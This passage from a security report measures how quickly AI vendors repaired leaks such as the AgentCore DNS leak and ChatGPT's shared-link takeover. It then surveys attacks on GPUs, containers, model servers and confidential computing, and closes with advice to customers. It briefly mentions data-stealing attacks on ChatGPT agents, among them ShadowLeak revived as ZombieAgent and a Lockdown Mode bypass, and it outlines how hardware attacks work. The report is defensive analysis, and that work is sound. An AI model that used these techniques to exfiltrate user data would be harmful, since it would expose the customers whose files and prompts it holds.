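| 20% | 5% | 33% | 77% |

Older research suggests a rate near the one in the top row. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year, or roughly 0.5% a month. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the figure at 15–20% a year, or between 1% and 2% a month. A rate of 5% a month is about 45% a year, well above both estimates. But both studies covered installed software, such as browsers and phone operating systems, and they predate AI agents that can search for flaws.

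In one real example of rediscovery, Unit 42 reported the same AgentCore leak 77 days after BeyondTrust did. The model gives a 12% chance of a second discovery within that time if the rediscovery rate is 5% a month, and a 40% chance if it is 20%. One case can't establish the rate, especially one known only because the second finder came forward. It does show that the higher rates are plausible for a new AI service that makes a bold promise of isolation, since such a service attracts many researchers at once.

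#### What the model leaves out

The model starts at zero on the day of the report, as if nobody else could have found the flaw earlier. If a flaw has been open for years, the chance that someone found it before the report may be larger than the chance added by a slow fix. This is one reason the date the flaw was introduced matters, and why a vendor should search its logs even after fixing a flaw in a day.

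The estimate also stops being valid once the attack is published. The estimated chance that someone had independently discovered the AgentCore attack had reached about 28% when BeyondTrust published on day 196. From then on, anyone could read how the attack worked and download code for it. The 31% figure for day 226 therefore far understates the chance that somebody had the technique, since thousands of people may have had it by then.

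Some finders also report a flaw rather than exploit it, as Unit 42 did. If one finder in four would misuse the flaw, a 5% monthly chance of discovery means a 1.25% monthly chance of malicious discovery, or about 9% over 226 days. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the public record overstates the share of honest finders because thieves have no reason to announce their discoveries.

Finally, the model doesn't account for damage. A 1% chance that someone can take over any account with a link could be worse than a 30% chance that someone can learn which fonts a sandbox has installed. The model also leaves out what happens after discovery, when an attacker still has to get a malicious file or message to a suitable victim. It is most useful for comparing two delays in fixing the same flaw, because the damage and the difficulty of the attack stay roughly the same.

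### Outside yardsticks

Government patching deadlines and company measurements of patching times are imperfect benchmarks for a hosted AI platform. Most apply to customers installing an existing fix, whereas a hosted vendor has to write the fix first.

A 2021 directive from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, required federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The default deadline was two weeks for flaws with recently assigned CVE identifiers, but CISA can set a shorter one, as it did in July 2025 when it allowed one day for a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment. The deadlines apply only to flaws on CISA's list, which must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The AgentCore leak had no known CVE and no known victims, so no such deadline would have applied. The two-week default is still a useful guide to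 what a government considers urgent.

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, offers a closer comparison because its rules bind the cloud provider. Its traditional monitoring rules allowed 30 days from discovery to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. AWS scored the AgentCore leak at 7.5, which is high. The company's first fix took twice the 30-day limit, and its lasting fix came 46 days after the 180-day limit for a low-risk flaw. OpenAI fixed the shared link in eight days, well within the 30-day limit.

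FedRAMP also lets providers request exceptions, such as when a repair would break something the service needs. Preserving access to S3 would have been a weak reason for AWS to request one, since its lasting fix left that access working. A newer FedRAMP standard, first published in 2025, relies less on a single severity label. It sets shorter targets for flaws that attackers can reach from the internet and are likely to exploit, and it recognises partial measures that reduce the harm while the full repair continues.

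Measured repair times are much longer than the deadlines in the rules. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 54% of the flaws it tracked in network-edge devices, and took a median of 32 days. Veracode's *State of Software Security 2025* put the average time to fix flaws in companies' own software at 252 days, up from 171 five years earlier. AWS was slightly faster than that average.

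The comparison makes AWS look better than it should, though, because Veracode counts everything its code scans find, including many minor faults that nobody has shown how to exploit. An outside researcher had shown AWS a working remote shell after seven weeks. A closer figure comes from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorised attacks on a customer's systems). According to its *State of Pentesting Report 2025*, customers had fixed just 21% of the serious flaws its testers found in generative AI applications. A fix after 226 days is better than no fix, but the comparison mainly shows how low the usual standard is. Measured times describe the delays companies get away with, so the rules are a better test of what customers should accept.

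### Faster discovery and hurried patches

AI agents make a given delay more dangerous because they let more people search for flaws at lower cost. Hacktron used a model to find a way into the software behind OpenAI's forum, and Cato's agents refined the attacks on Copilot. If such tools raise the rate of independent discovery from 5% to 20% a month, a vendor that wants to keep the chance of rediscovery below 5% has about eight days to release a fix instead of 31. At 1% a month it would have had 156 days, so a schedule that was prudent a few years ago may now be too slow.

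AI can also help write and test fixes, but it can't remove every cause of delay. A person still has to decide whether a behaviour is a flaw, and engineers have to learn which customers depend on it. Faster programming would have saved AWS little of its 226 days, most of which came after the first fix.

Hurrying a patch also has drawbacks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, though many people suspected a common cause. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

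The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. No technical details were published to support that explanation, and it covers only one of the week's five failures. The week is therefore weak evidence that fast patching is causing computer failures around the world, but reasonable evidence that it can bring down an important system run by capable people.

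To roughly weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of a leak, suppose an extra week of testing reduces the chance that a patch causes an outage from 10% to 2%. If the chance that somebody else finds the flaw is 5% a month, waiting a week adds about 1.1 percentage points to the risk of discovery. The vendor should take the extra week unless a leak would do at least seven times as much harm as an outage. At 20% a month, the delay adds 4.5 points, and the vendor should skip the extra week if a leak would do even twice as much harm.

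The outage figures are invented, and a real vendor would need its own. But the calculation explains why reasonable engineers disagree. A team that remembers the last outage will focus on the eight points saved by testing, while a security team will focus on the discovery rate, which it can't measure and may well overestimate.

Hosted vendors can avoid much of this trade-off by releasing a patch to a small share of sessions, watching for errors and then extending it. Vendors of installed software have less control over the pace. Attackers can still exploit unpatched sessions during a staged release, so it works best over hours or days.

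### A fair verdict

How long a fix can acceptably take should depend on the flaw's severity, judged by what an attacker can get and how little the victim has to do. The shared-link flaw gave an attacker control of an account after one click. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI first rated it P2 and then P1, its most serious category. A hosted vendor should contain a flaw like that, or any leak that lets an outsider read a customer's private files, within about a week and complete the repair within 30 days. The week comes from the faster discovery rate in the model, and the 30 days from FedRAMP's limit for high-risk flaws. A fix can reasonably take longer if the leak requires several unlikely steps by the victim.

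Once an attack is public, even a week is too long to leave it uncontained, and the vendor should act the same day if it can. OpenAI fixed the sign-in flaw behind its forum in about 14 hours on a Saturday, so a large AI company can move that fast when it considers a flaw serious enough.

Temporary protection can make a slow fix acceptable, but only if it covers every path an attack could take. An October 2026 bug in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers, could let an attacker run commands using malformed compressed data. According to Firerun's *Node.js Brotli Bug Allows RCE, and Vercel's WAF Only Covers Inbound* (2026), Vercel added free firewall rules for every customer on the day the patch came out. The rules blocked malicious data arriving from outside through Vercel's network, but not data that a customer's own program fetched from another server. Only the patched version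 of Node.js could handle that data safely.

Vercel deserves credit for acting quickly and for disclosing the gap. Anyone judging the response should record one date for the partial protection and another for the complete repair, and count only the second as the fix. Node.js 20 will never receive a patch, so customers using it also had to move to a newer version themselves, and their repair date depends partly on when they did.

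OpenAI could probably have contained the shared-link flaw sooner by switching off previews in shared conversations when it confirmed the danger on 21 October, though this would have annoyed some users for five days. Vendors should get very little credit for a workaround that each customer has to build, such as the DNS firewall for AgentCore.

A fast repair that blocks only the published attack may be less useful than a slower one that fixes the underlying weakness. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that Radware needed only modest effort to revive ShadowLeak as ZombieAgent after OpenAI had blocked it. When a close variant works, whoever is judging the fix should reopen the first case and measure the time from the original report until the vendor blocks the variant too. A variant that uses a new feature or an unrelated weakness should be treated as a new case. The Lockdown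 Mode bypass and the shared-link takeover both involved ChatGPT's previews, but Check Point told The Hacker News that they were different vulnerabilities, so the second does not show that the first repair was incomplete.

This rule may make vendors hesitate to release a useful partial fix, since it could later count as a failure. They can prevent that by stating that the fix is partial and giving a date for the rest of it.

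Outsiders can better trust a verdict on a vendor's speed when the vendor discloses when the flaw was introduced, first known, contained and completely repaired, and when customers were told, even if the dates are embarrassing. OpenAI admitted that it already knew about the DNS leak, but without a date the admission raises more doubt than it removes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use, but this does not show how quickly OpenAI responded.

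A customer who doesn't have the dates should ask for them in writing and, until they arrive, assume the flaw has existed since the affected feature launched. A company that has used ChatGPT's code tools for two years may then have to review two years of uploaded files. That is a lot of work for customers when the vendor could probably give the dates in one sentence.

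## Flaws in AI chips and the software that runs them

OpenAI could fix the shared-link flaw in eight days because it ran the affected web pages. A flaw in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculations, usually takes longer to fix. The chip maker has to develop a fix, and then a server maker, a cloud provider and the AI platform may each have to test it, install it or pass it on.

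When a customer sends a prompt to a hosted model, a program called the model server groups it with other customers' prompts and sends the batch to a GPU. The model server often runs in a container, a light form of isolation in which programs share the host machine's operating system. The GPU's driver runs on the host with high privileges and controls which parts of the GPU's memory each program can use. Firmware on the chip carries out the driver's instructions. A fault in any of these layers can expose a prompt, even if the chat interface is well built.

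### Data left in GPU memory

Each group of cores on a GPU has a small, fast working memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs. An attacker who could run a program on the same GPU could copy any data the previous program had left there.

On one AMD card, each copy yielded about 5.5 MB, and a single question to a small language model leaked about 181 MB in total. The attacker used the leaked fragments to identify the model, which had to be publicly downloadable. They then picked out the numbers entering the model's last layer and ran that layer themselves, which reproduced most of the victim's answer.

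Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that the security firm had worked with CERT/CC since September 2023 to warn seven GPU makers of the flaw. Koo and Sarvepalli, who wrote CERT/CC's note on it, credit the Khronos Group, an industry body that maintains GPU programming standards, with helping to coordinate. Apple first replied three days before publication. SC Media reports that Intel never replied, although the Intel GPUs that Trail of Bits tested were not affected. NVIDIA and Arm said their chips were also unaffected.

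AMD's fix is a new operating mode that clears memory between programs and stops them from running side by side. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the mode slows down shared GPUs and is off by default. Installing the new driver without turning the mode on therefore leaves the leak in place. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024, but the update that separates virtual machines on its MI210 data-centre card came out in June 2025, about 21 months after the coordination began.

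*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports similar leftovers in the host's main memory. The researchers put unique strings into prompts for a model that ran partly on a GPU. A snapshot of the host's memory contained nine of the sixteen strings immediately after one request, and all of them after two more. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers could recover the prompts of 11 out of 12 earlier tenants. The paper examines consumer software, so a large platform may do better. An attacker would first need a way to read the host's memory, but could then also steal prompts from customers who have already finished.

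### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program rapidly opens the same row many thousands of times, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip bits there, a fault known as Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to change data in rows they don't have permission to access.

Rowhammer had affected ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The attack flipped only eight bits, but flipping a single bit could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy by 56% to 80%. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, and flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply that number by 65,536, turning a weight of 0.1 into about 6,554.

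This attack spoiled a model's answers without revealing any data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same fault to steal data. A GPU keeps page tables, which record the physical memory that each program's addresses refer to. The researchers flipped a bit in their own program's page table so that one entry pointed to another page table. They could then rewrite that table and read or change anything in the GPU's memory. They took secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptography library while another program was using it, and copied language-model weights.

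GPUBreach then took over the host machine. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's main memory a device can reach, normally blocks this kind of attack. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two other teams' attacks required the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings. GPUBreach worked with it on because NVIDIA's driver trusted some data that the GPU could change. According to the University of Toronto, the takeover took less than 20 seconds. Google paid the researchers $600, and NVIDIA said it might update its existing security notice.

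#### Error correction

That July 2025 notice recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC appears to add one byte to every 16 bytes of data, which lets the GPU repair one flipped bit per group and detect two. If three bits flip, the GPU may change the wrong bit and continue with corrupt data. ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

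ECC stopped all these attacks until August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated it. The memory also has a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of any row a program opens unusually often. Earlier attacks evaded it by opening decoy rows as often as the rows that caused the bit flips. The Toronto team discovered that the defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals and timed the attack around it, which left more time to open the rows that cause flips. They got about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*.

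With so many bit flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one double error per hour, and each one crashed the GPU along with every job on it. Some double errors also let the attacker take over the host, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after detecting the error and the takeover takes less than one. This worked only with the IOMMU off. The team also found one triple error, which ECC did not catch and which let them take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Finding a usable error took about four days of preparation.

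The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack takes over the host on four types of card with error correction (ECC) on. The research paper shows this only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three types from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on.

The largest AI platforms mostly use server chips with a stacked memory called HBM, and the team saw no flips in the HBM cards it tested. The Next Web also relays a report that the attack could work on NVIDIA's A100 server chip, which has a similar grade of ECC. An attacker would first have to flip three bits in the A100's HBM, which nobody has demonstrated. But researchers have flipped bits in an older generation of HBM in laboratory tests, so the memory is not immune in principle. For now, the danger is greatest on cheaper workstation cards that small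 cloud providers share among tenants.

### Firmware and drivers

Firmware has access to everything on the chip, so malicious firmware can bypass protections that stop ordinary programs. *FAARM* (2025) discusses an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. The attacker replaced the firmware of the small controller that schedules the GPU's work and could then copy data out of protected memory at more than 40 MB a second. The GPU checked which programs could use the protected memory but did not check the firmware. *FAARM* proposes checking the firmware's origin. Nobody has demonstrated this attack on the large GPUs in AI data centres.

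Servers' main processors have had a related problem. AMD's processors are designed to accept only microcode (the lowest-level instructions in the chip) that carries AMD's signature. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Google found a weakness in the signature check that let an attacker who controlled the host load their own microcode. AMD fixed this with an update.

Flaws in drivers are far more common. On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Of these, 98 were in the display driver, and NVIDIA rated 63 of those as high severity. Some let a program read or write outside its own memory. NVIDIA released corrected drivers for all of them.

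The worst of the 114 vulnerabilities was CVE-2026-47574, which scored 9.9 and affected the Linux version of the vGPU manager, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports. The vGPU manager runs on the host and divides one GPU among several virtual machines. A CVSS version 3 score above 9.8 requires a change of scope, so NVIDIA presumably judged that one tenant's virtual machine could harm the host or other tenants.

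Driver flaws often have a "local" attack vector, meaning that the attacker must already be running a program on the machine. That requirement offers some reassurance to an office manager but none to a cloud provider, which rents its GPUs to strangers who run their own programs on them.

### Containers on a shared host

A container needs access to the host's driver to use a GPU, and many AI services provide it through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a CVSS score of 9.0. The toolkit ran a set-up program on the host with full privileges, and that program inherited settings from the container. A hostile customer could include a setting that made the program load the customer's own code, giving them control of the host. On a shared machine, this would have exposed every other customer's data and models.

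NVIDIA released a corrected toolkit. Operators who could not update immediately could switch off the feature that contained the fault.

Wiz had reported a similar escape from the same toolkit the year before and advises operators not to rely on containers alone to separate customers. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because each tenant gets a separate operating system. The ChatMate attack, which escaped from a container in 2026, supports this advice, but virtual machines also have limits. That year, PwnEscape exposed host memory to virtual machines, and the September flaw affected the vGPU manager, which keeps virtual machines apart on a GPU.

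### Model servers

A model server can mix up two customers' data even when the chip, driver and container all work correctly. As a model processes a prompt, the server stores intermediate results, called keys and values, so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new word. It keeps these results for many customers at once.

*Here is a GIFT* (2026) reports an attack on vLLM, a widely used open-source model server. The researchers simulated two users, Alice and Bob, who simultaneously sent greetings containing their names. The attack made the server reuse the first user's stored results when calculating the other's answer, leaking data from one conversation into the other. Isolating programs from each other doesn't prevent this, because a single program handles both requests by design. The paper proposes tracking which user each piece of data on the GPU belongs to.

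The test used invented users, so it does not show that any public service leaked this way. Ordinary software flaws in model servers are easier to repair. NVIDIA updated its Triton Inference Server in August 2026, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported the update a day later in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026). An AI platform that runs Triton itself can install such an update without waiting for a server maker or a cloud provider.

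### Confidential computing

Most of these attacks matter because whoever controls the host can read the data on it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs by encrypting the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. An attacker who escaped from a container to such a host should be unable to read the prompts in the protected virtual machines.

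Customers can't see any of this, so they rely on attestation. The hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's software checks one statement from the processor and another from the GPU before it sends any data.

The cost is often modest. *πCreds* (2026) notes that many language-model workloads slow down very little in this mode.

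#### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware behind these promises. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk.

The recordings are useful because the processor produces the same encrypted version each time it writes the same data to the same address (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An attacker can match repeated patterns to known values and gradually work out secrets. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers recovered attestation keys this way, in some cases from fully updated machines that Intel's checks listed as trustworthy.

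Anyone who has such a key can sign false statements. The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They did not have to break the GPU's encryption, because NVIDIA's check also depends on the processor's statement. *πCreds* concludes that stealing an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, still describes the repeating encryption as a feature of current products and says that correcting it requires changes to the processor's hardware. A software update can't remove the weakness from servers already in use.

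#### What "out of scope" means

A vendor that declares physical attacks out of scope does not promise that its product will resist them. It may still publish advice, but it accepts no duty to fix the weakness, and customers should not expect a patch.

Chip makers have a reasonable case, because a determined person with physical access to a server can do almost anything to it, and stronger memory encryption has drawbacks. Intel once sold a version of its protection for personal computers that changed the encryption on every write, and *TEE Anchor* notes that it resisted this class of attack. But that version protected only a small area of memory, and an AI server may have to protect hundreds of gigabytes. The interposer also has to be inside the machine, so a remote attacker can't use it.

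The exclusion is worse for customers whose data is in another company's building. Confidential computing appeals to a hospital or bank mainly because the provider can't read the data, but the provider's staff are the people who can open the server, and they could be bribed or ordered to do it. The equipment for such an attack is also getting cheaper. KU Leuven reported in 2025 that its Battering RAM attack used a module costing less than €50 on servers with an older type of memory.

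The chip maker's exclusion of physical attacks is fair if the customer bought protection from other tenants and from administrators working remotely, since TEE.fail gives neither of them access to the data. It is unfair if the cloud provider advertised that even its own employees could not reach the data and mentioned physical attacks only in a technical appendix. In that case the customer still has to trust the provider, because only the provider's locks, cameras and staff rules protect against those attacks.

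*TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist these attacks better than other locations do. This offers some reassurance to customers of a large cloud provider, but much less to customers of a small firm that rents space in a shared building. Ordinary attestation does not help customers tell which kind of provider they are using, because it identifies the chip and its software but not who can open the case.

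#### Other limits of attestation

Attestation can also fail without physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites ÆPIC Leak, an older flaw in Intel processors that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software. Intel's protection was supposed to stop attacks of that type.

Even a truthful attestation only identifies the software that the machine loaded. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws or that it prevents data from leaking. A sandbox that allows outside DNS lookups would pass the check, because the vendor intended to run it.

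### Four kinds of remedy

These flaws differ most in what it takes to remove them:

| Remedy | Flaws | Who has to act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Container escape, most driver flaws, model-server flaws | Whoever runs the affected software | Testing and a restart |
| Setting | Leftover memory on AMD GPUs; the weaker bit-flip attacks | The host's administrator | Slower shared GPUs; with ECC, 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed |
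| New hardware | Bit flips that defeat ECC; repeating memory encryption | Chip and memory makers, then whoever buys the servers | Replacing working machines |
| Physical security | TEE.fail and Battering RAM, until new hardware arrives | The data centre's operator | Guards, locks and inspections |

Some attacks need more than one fix. GPUBreach combined bit flips, which come from the memory, with a driver that didn't check data it should have. NVIDIA could protect the host by correcting the driver, but the attacker could still read other programs' GPU memory.

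To defend against GPUThor, NVIDIA recommends using ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors, and setting stricter rules on sharing. OSG (2026), the security team of a network that shares computers among US researchers, relayed this advice and warned that a driver update alone was not enough. ECC and the IOMMU together block most of the attack but not the triple-error route, although the Toronto team found only one such error on its A6000. A provider that wants to protect tenants from each other on these cards should stop sharing cards among them, which means buying more cards or raising prices.

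### How a fix reaches the customer

GPUThor's public dates show who learned about the attack, and when:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | The researchers report the attack to NVIDIA | 0 |
| 21 August | NVIDIA publishes its notice | 114 |
| 25 August | The embargo ends, the paper appears and OSG warns its sites | 118 |
| 15 November | Planned release of the attack code | 200 |

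The researchers also told Google, Microsoft and AWS before publication, so those companies could check their cards and move tenants privately. OSG's warning to its sites is dated the day the paper appeared. OSG said its pool had included two older types of NVIDIA card with the same class of memory, but NVIDIA had not confirmed whether they were vulnerable, so administrators had to judge the risk themselves.

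Most of the delay came before NVIDIA's notice. An embargo normally gives the vendor time to write a patch, but no patch could remove this flaw, and the advice was to use existing settings. For 114 days, NVIDIA knew of an attack that defeated ECC while its public guidance still presented ECC as the main defence. NVIDIA did need time to test its other products, and an early warning would have told attackers where to look. But in May it could still have published a short notice that did not describe the attack but advised operators to turn on the IOMMU and stop sharing these cards. In the similar case of GPUHammer in 2025, NVIDIA took 175 days to publish advice to turn on ECC.

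#### Smaller operators

When a patch exists, early access to it is valuable. AMD gave its customers the microcode fix under embargo in December 2024, about seven weeks before the public learned of the flaw. Large cloud providers can use a period like that to update thousands of servers. A university or a small GPU cloud usually starts patching on the day of the announcement, when attackers also start working on the flaw.

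The container escape left smaller operators very little time to patch. Wiz reported it on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. The contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, lists 5 June as the date of the report to NVIDIA in *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), which would make the interval 40 days. Wiz published a complete working attack two days after the bulletin. On 18 July, Nussbacher (2025), in *Yet another Nvidia security issue*, forwarded Wiz's post to a mailing list for Israeli academic computing centres, so any centre that first heard of the flaw there did so a day after the attack code was published.

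Official records can lag as well. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a CISA assessment, dated 18 July, that lists exploitation as "none". In CISA's scheme, "none" means no known attack and no public attack code, but Wiz's code had been online since the previous day. An operator who used this field to decide what to patch first could have ranked the flaw too low.

#### Gaps between companies

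A fix can also get stuck between two companies. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, an operator who looked after a financial company's Dell servers asks about a driver flaw with a score of 8.8. Dell's support staff had sent the operator to NVIDIA, but the operator had no NVIDIA support licence and so turned to the forum. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026) shows that Dell does pass on NVIDIA's driver fixes for its personal computers. A financial company presumably pays for support to avoid relying on a public forum, but one post can't establish how often server owners have this problem.

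The operator also asked whether patching was necessary, since the servers had no outside connection and exploiting the flaw required local access. Waiting for the next planned maintenance is reasonable if every user of those servers is trusted and nobody brings in outside models or code. It is no longer reasonable once someone loads a model downloaded from the internet, because hostile code could come with it.

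NVIDIA's notice goes to the people who run the GPUs, and customers of a hosted AI platform are the furthest removed from them. Even the company that sells the AI service may not know whether ECC is on if it rents its GPUs from someone else.

### Claims of hidden access and remote shut-off

So far the chip maker has repaired the flaws, but some governments worry that it could add one on purpose. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence.

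NVIDIA denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because criminals could exploit them too.

Both sides had interests at stake, since the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and NVIDIA could lose billions of dollars in sales. American politicians had also given the suspicion some basis. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way of verifying their location. But a feature required by public law would not be hidden, and a chip can report its location without giving anyone a way to shut it down.

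The accusation would be easier to prove than the denial. An accuser could name the trigger, and independent laboratories could try it on chips they had bought themselves. A copy of NVIDIA's firmware with a valid signature and an undocumented remote command would also be strong evidence. Investigators would still have to show intent, since engineers sometimes leave testing commands in a product by mistake. Internal documents or testimony could settle whether the command was left in deliberately.

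NVIDIA can't prove that nothing is hidden, but it could make its denial more convincing by letting outside examiners read the firmware's source code, build it themselves and confirm that the result matches the firmware on chips already sold. This wouldn't rule out something hidden in the circuits. Examiners can photograph a chip under a microscope, but a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and finding nothing in one chip doesn't guarantee that the next is the same.

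Attestation does not show whether the manufacturer can be trusted, because the manufacturer issues the keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could produce valid attestations for a fake machine, and that nothing in the design would prevent it. The paper adds that this would not necessarily let them read data on a genuine machine that was already running.

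The public evidence does not support the claim about the H20. An operator who is still worried can put the machines on a network that allows only approved connections and record everything they try to send. This would block a shut-off command from outside and expose most attempts to send data out. It would not stop a function triggered by a date or a particular input.

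## Checking platform and chip providers as a customer

Customers can't inspect most of a hosted AI platform, but they can choose the vendor carefully, get some promises in writing, limit what the service can reach, and prepare for the disclosure of a flaw. Choosing a vendor and negotiating a contract mostly produce documents, so tight settings do more to limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

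### Before buying

A buyer can collect much of this evidence in a day or two, largely from public pages.

| Subject | Evidence that counts | Answer that should worry |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | A private reporting channel, a safe harbour and a target time for the first reply | "Contact support", or a ban on all testing |
| Past advisories | Dated notices for the hosted service, including flaws that needed no customer action | "We have never had a vulnerability" |
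| Repair record | Report and repair dates for two or three known flaws | An average repair time with no explanation of when the count starts |
| Isolation | A list of all traffic that can leave the sandbox, including name lookups | "Fully isolated" |
| Subcontractors | A current list, with the data each one handles | "Trusted partners" |
| Chips and drivers | The driver version in use, how soon the operator installs serious updates, and whether strangers share a GPU | "Our cloud provider looks after that" |

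A vendor may have no published flaws because it is careful, because it is new, or because it doesn't disclose them. The buyer should search for research on the product, choose one reported attack, and ask the vendor when that attack stopped working and which logs it searched. Questions this specific are hard to answer with standard marketing text.

Promises of isolation need the closest reading. In AWS re:Post's *Bedrock Agents Code Interpreter Execution Environment*, a customer of an older Amazon product asks whether sandboxed code could leak an attached file. The accepted answer is that the code has no internet access. Many people would have said the same of AgentCore's Sandbox mode while code running in it could still leak data through DNS. AWS had just withdrawn a similar promise about Sandbox mode when it said, in a March 2026 statement that BeyondTrust published, that VPC mode (which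 runs the code in the customer's own private network) "provides complete network isolation".

A better question is, "If code in the sandbox looks up a name under a domain we own, will our name server receive the query?" The answer is yes or no, and the customer can check it.

The subcontractor list matters because one company may sell the assistant, another supply the model and a third rent out the GPUs, and each may assume that another is responsible for a given protection. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, publishes a catalogue of AI security controls with separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud providers, customers and companies that combine services (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A buyer can use the catalogue to ask, for example, which company has turned on error correction. If two companies name each other, error correction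 may be off.

### What audits and certificates cover

Licensed accountants use the SOC 2 framework to assess a company's controls over its information systems, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, so it is the one to request. The accountant examines samples of evidence, such as approvals for software changes and lists of administrators. SOC 2 does not require anyone to test whether hostile code running in a sandbox can get data out.

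The report is still worth an hour's reading. The buyer should check that its system description names the AI product, because the audit may have covered only the vendor's older services. The buyer should also look at the exceptions the auditor found and the controls that are left to suppliers or customers.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is revising the SOC 2 framework. It is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It has also proposed changes to the rules for the system description (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

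An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor has examined how a company manages information security, including how it identifies risks and assigns responsibility for them. An ISO 42001 certificate shows the same for the management of AI. Neither certificate shows whether a particular sandbox leaks. Either may cover only some of the company's products, so the buyer also needs the scope statement.

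The CSA's catalogue is more specific. Version 1.1, released in July 2026, has 247 control objectives and a questionnaire of 320 questions. By Bregkou's count, ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of these objectives, partly covers 97 and misses five. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, fully covers 70 and misses 104, but 97 of those are general matters like physical security that it deliberately leaves to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These are the CSA's own ratings against its own catalogue, but they show that a vendor with only an AIUC-1 certificate needs to supply another audit.

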